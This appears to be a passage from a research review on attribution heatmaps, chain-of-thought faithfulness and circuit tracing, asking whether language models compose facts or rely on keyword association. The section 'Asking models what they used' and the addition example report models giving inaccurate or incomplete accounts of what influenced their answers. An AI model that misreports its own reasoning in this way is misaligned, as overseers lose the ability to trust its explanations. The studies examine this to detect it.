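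Holding the prefix fixed also changed the attribution ranking of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.63, and only about half of the top five tokens were the same. Changing the output value being explained had a similar effect. The correlation was 0.62 between scores for the logit and the probability, 0.57 between the logit and the log-probability, and 0.47 between the probability and the log-probability.

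The last figure is surprising, because a token's probability p and its logarithm always rise and fall together. Their gradients are related by

∇p = p × ∇(log p).

At any single input, p is the same factor for every token, so the gradient norm and input times gradient would rank the tokens identically for both. The disagreement must therefore come from adding up gradients along the path from the baseline, because p changes along that path.

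Integrated gradients also lost completeness on this model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. As the input moves from the baseline to the real prompt, the router switches experts and the output jumps, which gradients don't capture. For example, if an output rises smoothly by 1 along the path and also jumps by 1 halfway, it changes by 2 in total, but the scores add up to only 1.

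Nguyen tested 60 of the questions with different numbers of points on the path. The median gap between the scores and the real change was 56 percent of that change with 20 points, 121 percent with 50 and 47 percent with 200. When Nguyen made the router keep the experts it had chosen for the real prompt, the gap fell to 37 percent with 50 points and 17 percent with 200. So using more points, the usual remedy, is unreliable unless the researcher also freezes the routing.

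The rankings were still somewhat useful. For 91 percent of the target tokens, removing tokens in order of their scores lowered the output faster than removing them at random. The size of the completeness gap was a poor predictor of how well a ranking did on this test.

### The self-attribution fallacy

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading high scores on the model's own words as evidence that the prompt didn't matter. Suppose a model's summary of a document contains an invented fact, and a heatmap for that fact highlights the words just before it in the summary. The heatmap only shows which earlier tokens helped to predict the next one, so a developer can't conclude from it that the document had nothing to do with the error. To find out whether a passage in the document led to the error, the developer has to hold the written summary fixed and score only the document.

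This mistake can make reasoning look like keyword use. "Los Angeles" is strongly associated with "United States", so the heatmap for the Olympics answer would look like clear evidence of association even if the model had correctly inferred the year from the actress and the city from the year.

Writing the answer step by step can also hide keyword use. In the altered riddle where a cowboy rides into town on Sunday and out on Monday, the words "cowboy" and "Sunday" might lead a model to write "The trick is that Sunday is the horse's name" before it gives its answer. The answer's highest attribution scores could then fall on this explanation, so the model would appear to be following its own reasoning even though the two keywords had prompted that sentence.

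Most wrong tokens in the STIM results were associated with the words just before them, but the question may still have contributed to the errors by prompting those words.

In long chains, attribution that holds the prefix fixed can miss a question word's influence on the answer. Once the model has written "Los Angeles", "Johansson" may have almost no further effect on "United States", because its influence passed through the first written sentence, which the method treats as given. To measure that influence, a method has to trace it from the question to each step and from there to the answer.

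### Tracing influence back to the question

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, developed a method called CAGE for this purpose. Its graph links pieces of text, usually sentences, and works with any attribution method that scores one output at a time:

1. For each sentence the model wrote, score every earlier sentence, including those in the prompt.
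2. Set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1. Call the result A(i → t) for the influence of sentence i on sentence t.
3. Add the indirect influence to the direct influence.

The third step uses the formula

total(i → t) = A(i → t) + Σ A(j → t) × total(i → j),

where the sum runs over the generated sentences j that come before t.

Suppose the final answer gets 0.6 of its score from a written step, 0.1 from the first sentence of the question and 0.3 from the second. The written step gets 0.9 of its own score from the first sentence and 0.1 from the second. The second sentence has three times as much direct influence on the answer as the first. CAGE also counts influence that passes through the written step, so it gives the first sentence 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the second 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

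Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they padded arithmetic word problems with the sentence "Unrelated sentence." and measured how evenly the scores were spread across the real sentences. A real sentence counted as covered if it received between half and one and a half times an equal share. With erasure as the underlying method, direct scores covered 19 to 26 percent of the real sentences, depending on the model, and CAGE covered 42 to 44 percent. With integrated gradients, CAGE raised coverage for two models and made almost no difference for the other two.

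This measure assumes that the model needed every real sentence about equally, which nobody had checked. The deletion tests don't depend on that assumption. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and recorded how quickly the original output became less probable. CAGE beat direct scores in every comparison, by an average of 16 percent on the word problems, so direct scores evidently miss some of the prompt's influence.

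Two features of CAGE limit what it can show about composition. First, it discards negative scores. If a model wrongly answers "frog" when asked for an animal that is not an amphibian, "not" may still have made "frog" less likely, but CAGE would set that score to zero, as if the model had ignored the word. Second, it rescales scores, so even a sentence that the model would have written regardless of the question passes a full unit of credit back to earlier text. Walker and Ewetz report that the results got much worse when they relaxed either rule.

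Tracing influence back through a text can also improve scores for reasons that have little to do with the model. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies the idea to conversations in which a model acts as an agent over many turns. On the TauBench dataset, tracing back turn by turn raised the share of true sources found from 18 to 87 percent for two attention-based methods. But it also raised the share from 39.8 to 76.5 percent for a method that only retrieved turns with a similar meaning and used no information from inside the model. Much of the gain may therefore come from how the conversations are organized.

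*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the whole response at once, which avoids the chain of separate scores. It sums the log-probabilities of all the response tokens, first with the real prompt and then with the prompt tokens of interest masked, and divides the difference among those prompt tokens. "Johansson" can then receive credit for making "born in 1984" likely, regardless of its direct effect on the final words. The scores can also be negative.

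DeltaTrace works backward through the network like an ordinary gradient method, but uses the average slope between the two runs instead of the slope at the real input. The function x / (1 + x) rises from 0 to 0.8 as x goes from 0 to 4, so its average slope is 0.2. Multiplying that slope by 4 gives the whole change of 0.8, which integrated gradients needed many points to compute.

In a deletion test on Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. On maths problems it scored 0.232 (lower is better), compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace, the method Pan and colleagues introduced. However, when two quantities are multiplied, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally, so it would give each token in the conjunctive model x₁x₂ a score of ½, the same as in the additive model. Its scores cover the written steps better but still don't show whether the model combined anything.

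### Scoring every step against every other

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, wanted to know how each step of a chain depends on each earlier one. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the question and the response into units such as sentences. It removes one unit at a time, runs the model on what is left and records the average log-probability of the tokens in each later unit. It then fits the formula

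log-probability of unit t = constant + Σ wᵢ,ₜ × (1 if unit i is present, 0 if not),

where the sum runs over all the units before t. The weight wᵢ,ₜ is the influence of unit i on unit t. A question of 5 sentences with a response of 45 takes 51 runs, including one on the full text, and these give the influence of every unit on every later one.

When each run removes one unit and large weights aren't penalized, the formula's fitted weights are just erasure scores. Like other erasure scores, they can underestimate a unit's importance when another unit repeats its content, which matters here because models often restate a result in a long chain. Removing pairs of units as well improved AttriCoT's results on school maths problems by less than 1 percent, perhaps because a plain sum can't represent redundancy.

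Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They removed up to a fifth of the units before the one being explained, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how much that unit's log-probability fell. On the school maths problems, AttriCoT did 3 to 19 percent better than the stronger version of Thought Anchors, an earlier method that masks sentences and measures the change in the model's whole probability distribution. On logic puzzles, the two methods were within 4 percent of each other. The test somewhat favours AttriCoT because AttriCoT's scores are based on the same quantity the test measures.

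The timing of the question's influence is more useful for assessing the keyword claim. Relative to the earlier steps, the question's influence was high at the start of a response, fell, and then rose to a peak between the middle and four-fifths of the way through. The peak came later for harder problems. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models go back to the question to check an answer they have already reached, but have not yet confirmed this. Either way, a heatmap of the last token alone would not show most of the places where the question has an effect.

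Early tokens can also directly affect much later reasoning, rather than only through the sentences in between. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that changing the first token of a chain substantially altered the length of the remaining reasoning, even when all the text in between stayed the same.

### Written steps that the model doesn't use

A chain of thought can look like careful reasoning even if the answer doesn't depend on it. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which the model uses as input for further computation, from reasoning text, which is what a person understands when reading the same tokens as English. What the person understands may not match how the model uses the tokens.

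Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this with small Transformers that they trained from scratch on arithmetic. Each example had the form

a × b − c → d − c → o,

where d is the product of a and b, and o is the answer. All numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do after 12. The researchers corrupted some of the numbers in the training data at random. To see what a trained model relied on, they replaced d with a random number and checked whether the answer changed.

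When few of the written steps in training were corrupt, the models used them, and the answer changed along with d. Above a certain level of corruption, the models kept their original answer, worked out directly from a, b and c. In one run, 1 percent of the questions and 10 percent of the written steps were corrupt. The model first learned to rely on the written step and was right about 90 percent of the time. With more training it switched to skipping the step, which worked better for that data, and was right about 99 percent of the time.

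The models tolerated more corruption before skipping the written step when reaching that step took two operations instead of one. This suggests that a model is more likely to use its written steps when the problem is hard to solve without them.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of shortcuts, using the task (a − b) × c → d × c → o. Some problems used addition instead of subtraction, and numbers wrapped around after 37. They treated c = 0, 2 or 19 as a cue that the answer was probably 0. Replacing the intermediate value d changed the answer less often when the cue was present. They concluded that models skip their written steps more when a shortcut is available.

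But the arithmetic alone produces much of this effect. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is, so even a model that always used the written step would keep its answer. If c is 19, it would keep its answer half the time. Averaged over the three cue values, a model that never skipped would keep its answer about 52 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent over all values of c. The study's other sign of skipping, a correct answer after a wrong written step, has the same problem. A fair test would replace d only with numbers that change the correct answer. The problem does not affect the results on corrupted data, because changing d there always changes d − c.

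A model can ignore a written step without answering by keyword association. If it ignores d, it still has to compute a × b − c, and it does so without writing anything down. Evidence that a model doesn't use its chain of thought therefore leaves open whether it composed the answer internally.

### Asking models what they used

Models don't always mention the parts of their input that they used, which limits what we can learn by asking them, although asking would be much easier than token attribution. In 2025, Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned them. According to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

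Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) extended the test to final answers in *Did the Model Use That?*, and also checked for the opposite error, in which a model credits information that made no difference. They asked eleven frontier models 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, each with a user's suggested answer, and told the models to end with a line naming any information they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer in at most one of the four repeats. They counted it as making no difference if the model rejected it, or adopted it and gave the same answer in at least three repeats.

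| Model | Credited the suggestion when it was influential (%) | Credited it when it made no difference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71 | 65 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 23 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 0 |

Nine of the eleven models credited an influential suggestion in at most 31 percent of cases. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, did so more often but also credited suggestions that had not influenced them. Wrong suggestions rarely influenced the frontier models, at most 6 percent of the time on trivia questions and 12 percent on questions about misconceptions, so the crediting rates are based on 126 to 396 cases per model.

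Training can improve these statements, but it has to target the part of the response where they appear. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning. The model then distinguished them from other suggestions with 74 percent accuracy in its reasoning, but with 50 percent accuracy, or chance level, in its final answer. Training the final statement directly, with labels from the removal test, raised its accuracy from 49 to 86 percent.

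Models are also poor at ranking their own steps. Wei and colleagues asked the four reasoning models to list the earlier units that mattered most for each step on the school maths problems. In the removal test, the best of these lists achieved only 40 to 54 percent of AttriCoT's score.

A suggested answer is about the most conspicuous cue a prompt can contain. If chains of thought usually leave out even that cue, then the absence of subtler associations from a chain of thought is very little evidence that the model didn't rely on them.

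### Composition spread over several simple steps

*Position* (2025) conjectures that a chain of thought breaks a complicated problem into smaller ones that each depend on only a few things. The Olympics example fits this well. Johansson's birth year, the host of the 1984 Games and the country Los Angeles is in are familiar facts that a model could recall individually by association, but the sequence still combines them correctly. Keyword association could therefore fairly describe how the model produced each token from the text before it without correctly describing how it got from the question to the answer.

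Anyone who claims that a reasoning model answers by keyword association therefore has to specify which of these they mean. A heatmap for the last token is evidence only about the first.

Some steps can't be made this simple. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) represents a task as a graph of steps in which separate branches sometimes have to merge. A model that has written down two people's birth years in different places must find both and compare them to decide who is older. Writing out the steps shortens the inference where branches merge, but the model must still relate their results to each other.

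A simple step can also go wrong through association. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave models examples of two operations, replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order, along with examples that combined both. "Rich Humble" should become "Poor Proud" and then "Proud Poor". Showing the intermediate result in the combined examples didn't reliably help. The models usually wrote two steps, but sometimes followed the wrong examples in the first step and applied the wrong operation.

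Choosing the steps also involves composition. A model that associates Johansson with the United States could write "Johansson is American" and give the same final answer. To distinguish this association from compositional inference, a researcher could ask about Emma Stone, who is also American but was born in 1988, when Seoul hosted the Games. The model has to write a new chain for this test, because the old sentence about Los Angeles would still make "United States" a more likely answer, whoever the question named.

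A second test would change the chain but not the question. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes comparing a direct answer with answers given after the model's own chain, a correct chain supplied by the researcher, a chain with a small error, and irrelevant text of the same length. If changing "1984" to "1988" in the first written sentence leads the model to continue with Seoul, the model is using the written chain. The irrelevant text is a necessary control because Greenblatt's filler experiments showed that extra tokens can improve a model's answers even when they contain no reasoning.

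## What tracing the internal computation shows

When a model answers immediately, it writes no chain of reasoning that researchers could edit. Any intermediate result exists only in its internal vectors, and a token heatmap can't show it because the heatmap scores only the tokens in the prompt. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the intermediate result would be Texas, a word that doesn't occur in the prompt. Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for such a result and then alter it to see whether the answer changes accordingly.

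### Features and feature graphs

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate a language model's feedforward layers. Its units, called features, are inactive most of the time and often respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or capital cities. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

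For a particular prompt, they then draw a feature graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and each edge has a strength:

influence of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t.

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5 (invented figures), the edge between them is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A feature's total input is the sum of the edges leading into it, and the feature becomes active if this sum passes a threshold.

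Ameisen and colleagues make the sums exact by holding the attention weights fixed and adding "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and leaves a graph that explains 20 percent less of the behaviour.

A feature graph separates the paths through which a token affects the output, which a token score combines into one number. But the graph describes an imitation of the model, so researchers have to test it on the original. They strengthen or suppress a group of features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. This is much like rewording a question, but it changes an intermediate result instead of a word.

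### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completed the Dallas prompt with "Austin", to which it gave a probability of 98 percent. The graph contained these paths:

- "Dallas" features, with some help from "state" features, activate "Texas" features.
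- "Capital" features activate features that promote the names of capitals in general.
- The "Texas" features and the capital-promoting features together make "Austin" more likely.
- A separate edge runs straight from "Dallas" to features that promote "Austin", without passing through Texas.

The first three paths form a two-step inference with Texas as the bridge entity. The last is the kind of direct link that keyword association predicts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps and also uses a shortcut.

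To test the role of Texas, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The prompt still named Dallas, but the model now answered "Sacramento". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports four more swaps of this kind. The last column of the table gives the multiplier that the researchers applied to the new features.

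| Replacement for Texas | New answer | Probability (%) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Sacramento | 97 | 2 |
| Georgia | Atlanta | 78 | 2 |
| British Columbia | Victoria | 92 | 8 |
| China | Beijing | 66 | 8 |
| Byzantine Empire | Constantinople | 93 | 8 |

Association with the words of a prompt about Dallas does not easily explain the answer "Constantinople". The model evidently has a step that takes a place and produces its capital, and this step also works for places other than the one the model was using.

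The swap doesn't measure how much the shortcut normally contributes. The "Dallas" features were still active, so the direct edge should still have favoured "Austin", but the swap outweighed it. The comparison was uneven, though, because the researchers pushed the "Texas" features to minus two times their original activation and doubled the "California" ones. In another test, they suppressed the "Dallas" features, and the model's output shifted to other state capitals, with Albany at 34 percent and Sacramento at 33. This test can't separate the two routes either, because suppressing "Dallas" cuts off both.

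A token heatmap of the prompt couldn't reveal that there were two routes. In a simplified version of the graph without thresholds, the influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is

direct edge + (Dallas → Texas) × (Texas → Austin).

If the direct edge is 1 and the other two edges are 2 each, the total is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. A model with no "Texas" features and a direct edge of 5 has the same total, so "Dallas" gets the same score in both models. If the models respond identically to every input, erasure and integrated gradients can't distinguish them either.

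The second step of the inference looks a lot like the Colosseum prompt. "Texas" makes words connected with Texas more likely, "capital" makes capitals more likely, and both make "Austin" more likely. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the capital-promoting features, the model gave completions that weren't capitals. Adding two associations may therefore be nearly enough for this step. But the whole process is compositional, because the model had to work out one of the two inputs, Texas, from the prompt.

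Other researchers have applied similar methods to the same example in open models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes feature graphs of the Dallas prompt for Gemma-2-2B. *ADAG* (2026) reports the results of steering groups of features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Steering a group labelled as concerning the first token of a capital made "Texas" the most likely answer, at 93.4 percent. Steering a group labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" most likely, but at only 52.7 percent, followed by "Oklahoma" at 22.1 percent and "Atlanta" at 11.8 percent. In this model, too, the place and the request for a capital seem to contribute separately to the answer. The graph also contained many weak groups for other states and capitals, which hardly affected the answer.

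### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku also combines two routes when it adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found that one set of features approximates the sum. It responds to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and leads to a feature for sums near 92. Another set computes the last digit exactly. It responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

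The last-digit route depends on a memorised fact, much as a person remembers that 6 and 9 make 15. The model also uses this fact in prompts that don't look like sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the same feature helped to predict the year 1995. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. An association between the tokens "36" and "1995" wouldn't explain why this edit produced 1998.

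When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, treat this as a latent shortcut and consider such explanations incomplete rather than false. That seems generous here, because the model described carrying where the graph showed an approximate route. Either way, the model's explanation would have been a poor guide to whether it was associating or calculating.

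### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers call them a biased sample. The examples show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can compose two facts internally, but not how often it does so.

The imitation is also imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feedforward layers of an 18-layer test model with features, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50 percent of a varied set of prompts. The test left out the easiest cases, using only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80 percent confident. When the researchers study a single prompt, the error nodes and fixed attention weights make the outputs match exactly. But as with token scores, the imitation can produce the same output through a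 different mechanism.

Because the graphs fix the attention weights, they can't show why a head attended to a particular position, a limitation they share with DePass. Ameisen and colleagues gave their test model "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar gap in the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku naming the opposite of "small". The features for opposites seemed to affect "large" by changing what the heads attended to, which the graph can't represent.

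In the Dallas example, the simplified graph has features for "capital", "state" and "Dallas", but none for "containing", the word that relates the state to the city. "Containing" may affect the answer through attention, or the model may assume the usual relation between a city and a state whatever the prompt says. The swaps don't show which, because they all keep the same wording.

During the interventions, the researchers hold features in the earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees some of the effects the graph predicts. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's output, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

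### Neurons that link the first entity to the last

Suppose a researcher edits a model so that it names France instead of Japan as the next host of the Olympic Games. If the model composes its answer to "Which continent will host the next Olympic Games?" from the host country and that country's continent, the answer should change from Asia to Europe. If the model links the Games directly to Asia, the answer should stay the same.

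In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion). They took 3,000 chains of two to four facts and counted how often the first and last entities in each chain occur together in Wikipedia. More than two-thirds of the pairs occur together at least once. "Jerry Rivers" and "Donald Trump" never do, while "Twitter" and "United States of America" occur together 35,435 times, which could help a model name the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO.

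The researchers edited the facts with three different methods and asked about each chain in three phrasings. For 15 to 24 percent of the chains, depending on the model and the method, at least one phrasing produced the old answer even though the model answered all the single-step questions correctly. Chains that produced the old answer in all three phrasings had entities that occur together more often. This is good evidence for association because it combines a behavioural test with an independent measure of co-occurrence. But the model could also give the old answer because the edit didn't carry over to the longer question, in which case it would be composing with an outdated fact.

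To find the neurons responsible, Ju and colleagues also applied integrated gradients to neurons instead of tokens and kept those with high scores. They then calculated what share of the neurons important for the single-step questions was also important for the chained question. They took a low share as a sign of a shortcut.

At the usual threshold, the overlap was 3.41 percent for pairs that occur together at most ten times and 2.89 percent for more frequent pairs. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the figures were 3.61 and 3.46 percent. The differences are in the predicted direction but small. The single-step questions also involved about ten times as many important neurons as the chained question, so the overlap had to be low whether or not the model used a shortcut.

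Switching off the neurons for the chained questions gives more direct evidence. In Llama 2, for pairs that occur together more than ten times, the share of chains with a surviving old answer fell from 29–32 percent to 21–25 percent. In GPT-J it fell by at most 4 percentage points. The share of chains with at least one correct new answer changed much less, by between −1.2 and +2.7 points across both models. Switching off the neurons suppressed the old answer more than it restored composition. Pan and colleagues call these "shortcut neurons" in their survey, but some of them may just promote the word "Asia", whether or not the model reaches it by a shortcut.

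### Arithmetic as a bag of words

Researchers can control what a small model has a chance to learn by training it from scratch. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer GPT-2 models on problems such as "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b", where the model has to give c immediately. All numbers wrap around after 22.

One model was trained only on problems whose steps appeared in the order needed to solve them. It correctly answered every test problem with up to five steps, 99 percent of those with six and nearly 90 percent of those with seven, although neither of the two longer lengths had appeared in its training. Lin and colleagues traced its computation by activation patching, which copies internal vectors from a run on a slightly different problem and measures how the output changes. When they changed the numbers in the first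 two steps but kept the second step's result the same, patching had little effect from the third step on, so the model was evidently passing on the result rather than the original numbers. When they prevented each token from attending beyond its own step, the model could no longer solve the problems.

Another model was trained on steps in shuffled order and learned something different. The table gives its accuracy on problems in the normal order, grouped by how many steps subtract a variable, as in "b=3−a".

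| Steps that subtract a variable | Three-step problems (%) | Five-step problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 92 |
| 1 | 83 | 20 |
| 2 | 35 | 4 |
| 3 | – | 5 |
| 4 | – | 3 |

Guessing one of the 23 possible numbers would be right about 4 percent of the time. If no step subtracts a variable, the example above reduces to 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, which a model can add in any order. With "b=3−a", the 6 and the 2 change sign, so adding the numbers as they appear gives the wrong result. The model trained on ordered steps made few errors on such problems, so a network of this kind can learn to solve them.

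Pan and colleagues call this shortcut a "bag-of-words" heuristic, though the label is a little loose because each number keeps its own sign. Like keyword association, the shortcut ignores how the parts are related, but it isn't keyword association in the ordinary sense because the model calculates an answer to a new problem. Shuffling in the training data, not in the test, caused the collapse they report. For the model with the shortcut, the order of the steps in the test hardly mattered, and its accuracy on five-step problems was between 37 and 43 percent in all three orders tested.

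Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in four large models from 2024, which also had to answer immediately. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to about 30 percent when two steps subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems that never subtracted a variable, so the number of steps doesn't explain the fall. The researchers didn't trace the computation in these larger models. They infer the shortcut from the similar pattern, but subtracting a variable may also make a genuine step-by-step calculation harder.

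### When the final answer appears before the bridge entity

If a model composes facts one after another, the bridge entity should appear in an earlier layer than the final answer. According to Pan and colleagues, a 2024 study by Biran and colleagues found this order when models answered two-step questions. Many errors occurred because the model identified the bridge entity too late. Copying vectors from later layers back into earlier ones corrected some of these errors by giving the model another chance to use them.

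Longer chains don't fit this picture as well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on real-world questions with two to four steps. They used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity in the chain could be read. This tool inserts a vector from one prompt into another prompt designed to make the model describe what the vector represents.

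They concentrated on questions that the model had answered correctly and whose individual facts it also got right. For Llama 3, they compared where the final answer and the first bridge entity appeared, whenever both were readable. The final answer appeared in an earlier layer than the bridge entity in 37.2 percent of two-step questions, 46.0 percent of three-step ones and 69.8 percent of four-step ones, a pattern they call layer-order inversion.

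The averages are less striking. In Llama 3, the final answer to a four-step question first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, at the last token of the prompt, while the first bridge entity appeared at layer 5.6, at the last token of the subject's name. For shorter chains, and for GPT-J at every length, the final answer came later than the bridge entity on average. Readings from early layers are noisy, and Patchscopes can produce a common country or city by chance. After Liu and colleagues filtered out the least relevant readings, the final answer still came first for four-step questions in Llama 3, but by less than a layer.

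In the recall-and-extract account, early layers recall a broad set of facts suggested by the context, which may include the final answer before the model has worked out the steps leading to it. Attention in later layers then extracts the information relevant to the question. The early recall is close to keyword association, but it is only one influence on the answer.

An entity can be readable from a vector even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model does, Liu and colleagues replaced individual activations with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing activations at the last tokens in early layers reduced the probability of the right answer more than replacing them at the subject, and the effect grew with the length of the chain. In Llama 3, replacing them at the last tokens had much less effect than replacing them at the subject. Llama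 3 therefore seemed to depend less on its early guess than GPT-J did, although it showed the clearest inversion.

Among the questions for which GPT-J knew every individual fact, it answered 408 correctly and 842 incorrectly. Llama 3 answered 1,214 correctly and 1,294 incorrectly under the same condition. When the models failed, the final answer was harder to read in early layers and often didn't stand out in later ones. By this account, a model can fail to compose facts because it recalls too little in the context of the longer question, rather than because a competing association overrides the correct answer.

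### Unwritten computation across filler tokens

Filler tokens, which made Gemini 3 Pro more accurate on two-step questions, can be as simple as a row of dots between the question and the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute at those positions. In one of the paper's questions, the model has to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80).

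| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler (%) | Kimi K2, without → with filler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Add a recalled fact to a given number | 54 → 72 | – |
| Add two recalled facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 35 |
| Find a letter in a recalled name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a system of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

The researchers read the vectors at the filler positions using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to each layer. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts correctly, the first number appeared at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

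The researchers then tested whether the model used this information. They paired 405 questions that differed in the first fact and copied the stored data at the filler positions from one question to the other. On average, this moved the source question's answer up 70 places in the model's ranking of possible answers, from 88th to 18th. Copying only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable produced 93 percent of this shift, while copying the other 41 moved the answer up just 12 places, so the number's position in the filler matters. The model switched completely to the source question's answer less often. In the task with one recalled fact, it did so 13 percent of the time with 100 dots.

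These results show how a heatmap of attention weights can mislead. Without filler, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 directed up to 15.8 percent of its attention to the question. With filler dots, that share fell to 3 or 4 percent in the same layer, while the dots received 13 to 18 percent. A heatmap would highlight the dots and make the question look unimportant, even though the dots were passing on what the model had computed from the question.

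Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They gave another language model, the judge, the 50 tokens that stood out most in each example and had it guess what the original model had been working on. The better of the two judges they tried succeeded in 82 to 94 percent of correctly answered examples. The judge relied partly on context such as the names of elements. For DeepSeek V3's sums of two facts, its success rate fell from 82.3 to 36.4 percent when it saw only numbers.

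The researchers chose tasks whose intermediate results are single numbers or names. The logit lens can find only information that corresponds to words in the vocabulary, so it would miss a relation such as "sued by" if the model represents it in some other form.

### Comparisons across many benchmarks

Tracing studies usually examine only a few kinds of prompt. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead evaluated 16 models on 24 benchmarks and looked for internal differences between tasks that mostly require recall and those that mostly require reasoning.

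The study's broadest internal measurements didn't separate recall from reasoning benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the number of near-zero values in the vectors of the lowest layers differed between benchmarks, but not significantly between recall and reasoning. This measurement largely reflected how the prompts ended. Adding "Answer:" to the end of every prompt reordered the benchmarks so much that the new order's correlation with the original was only 0.37.

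A more specific test found a difference between recall and reasoning questions. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the correct multiple-choice option from a model's internal vector before the model answered. On two recall benchmarks, the classifiers became more accurate in the middle and later layers of all three models tested. On two reasoning benchmarks, they were about as accurate as always guessing the most common option, except on Qwen, where they did somewhat better. This fits the idea that a model can recall an answer before it starts writing but has to work out a reasoned one as it goes. But a simple classifier can miss information encoded in another form, and Wang and colleagues describe all these findings as associations rather than causal mechanisms.

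They also replaced the correct option with "none of the above". On SciQ, a set of science questions, this sharply lowered accuracy in every model tested, and written reasoning only partly prevented the drop. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option had little effect. The researchers infer that the models depend on the right option being in the list. A general tendency to avoid "none of the above" would also produce both results.

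### Two routes to one answer

The Dallas graph shows that association and composition can operate together, since both routes can add to the same logits in the same run. This makes it hard to establish which route mattered. Suppose that each of two routes adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" relative to its only competitor, and nothing else favours either answer. The probability of "Austin" is then 99.8 percent with both routes and 95.3 percent with either one removed. A researcher who tested only one route, whichever it was, could conclude that it was unimportant.

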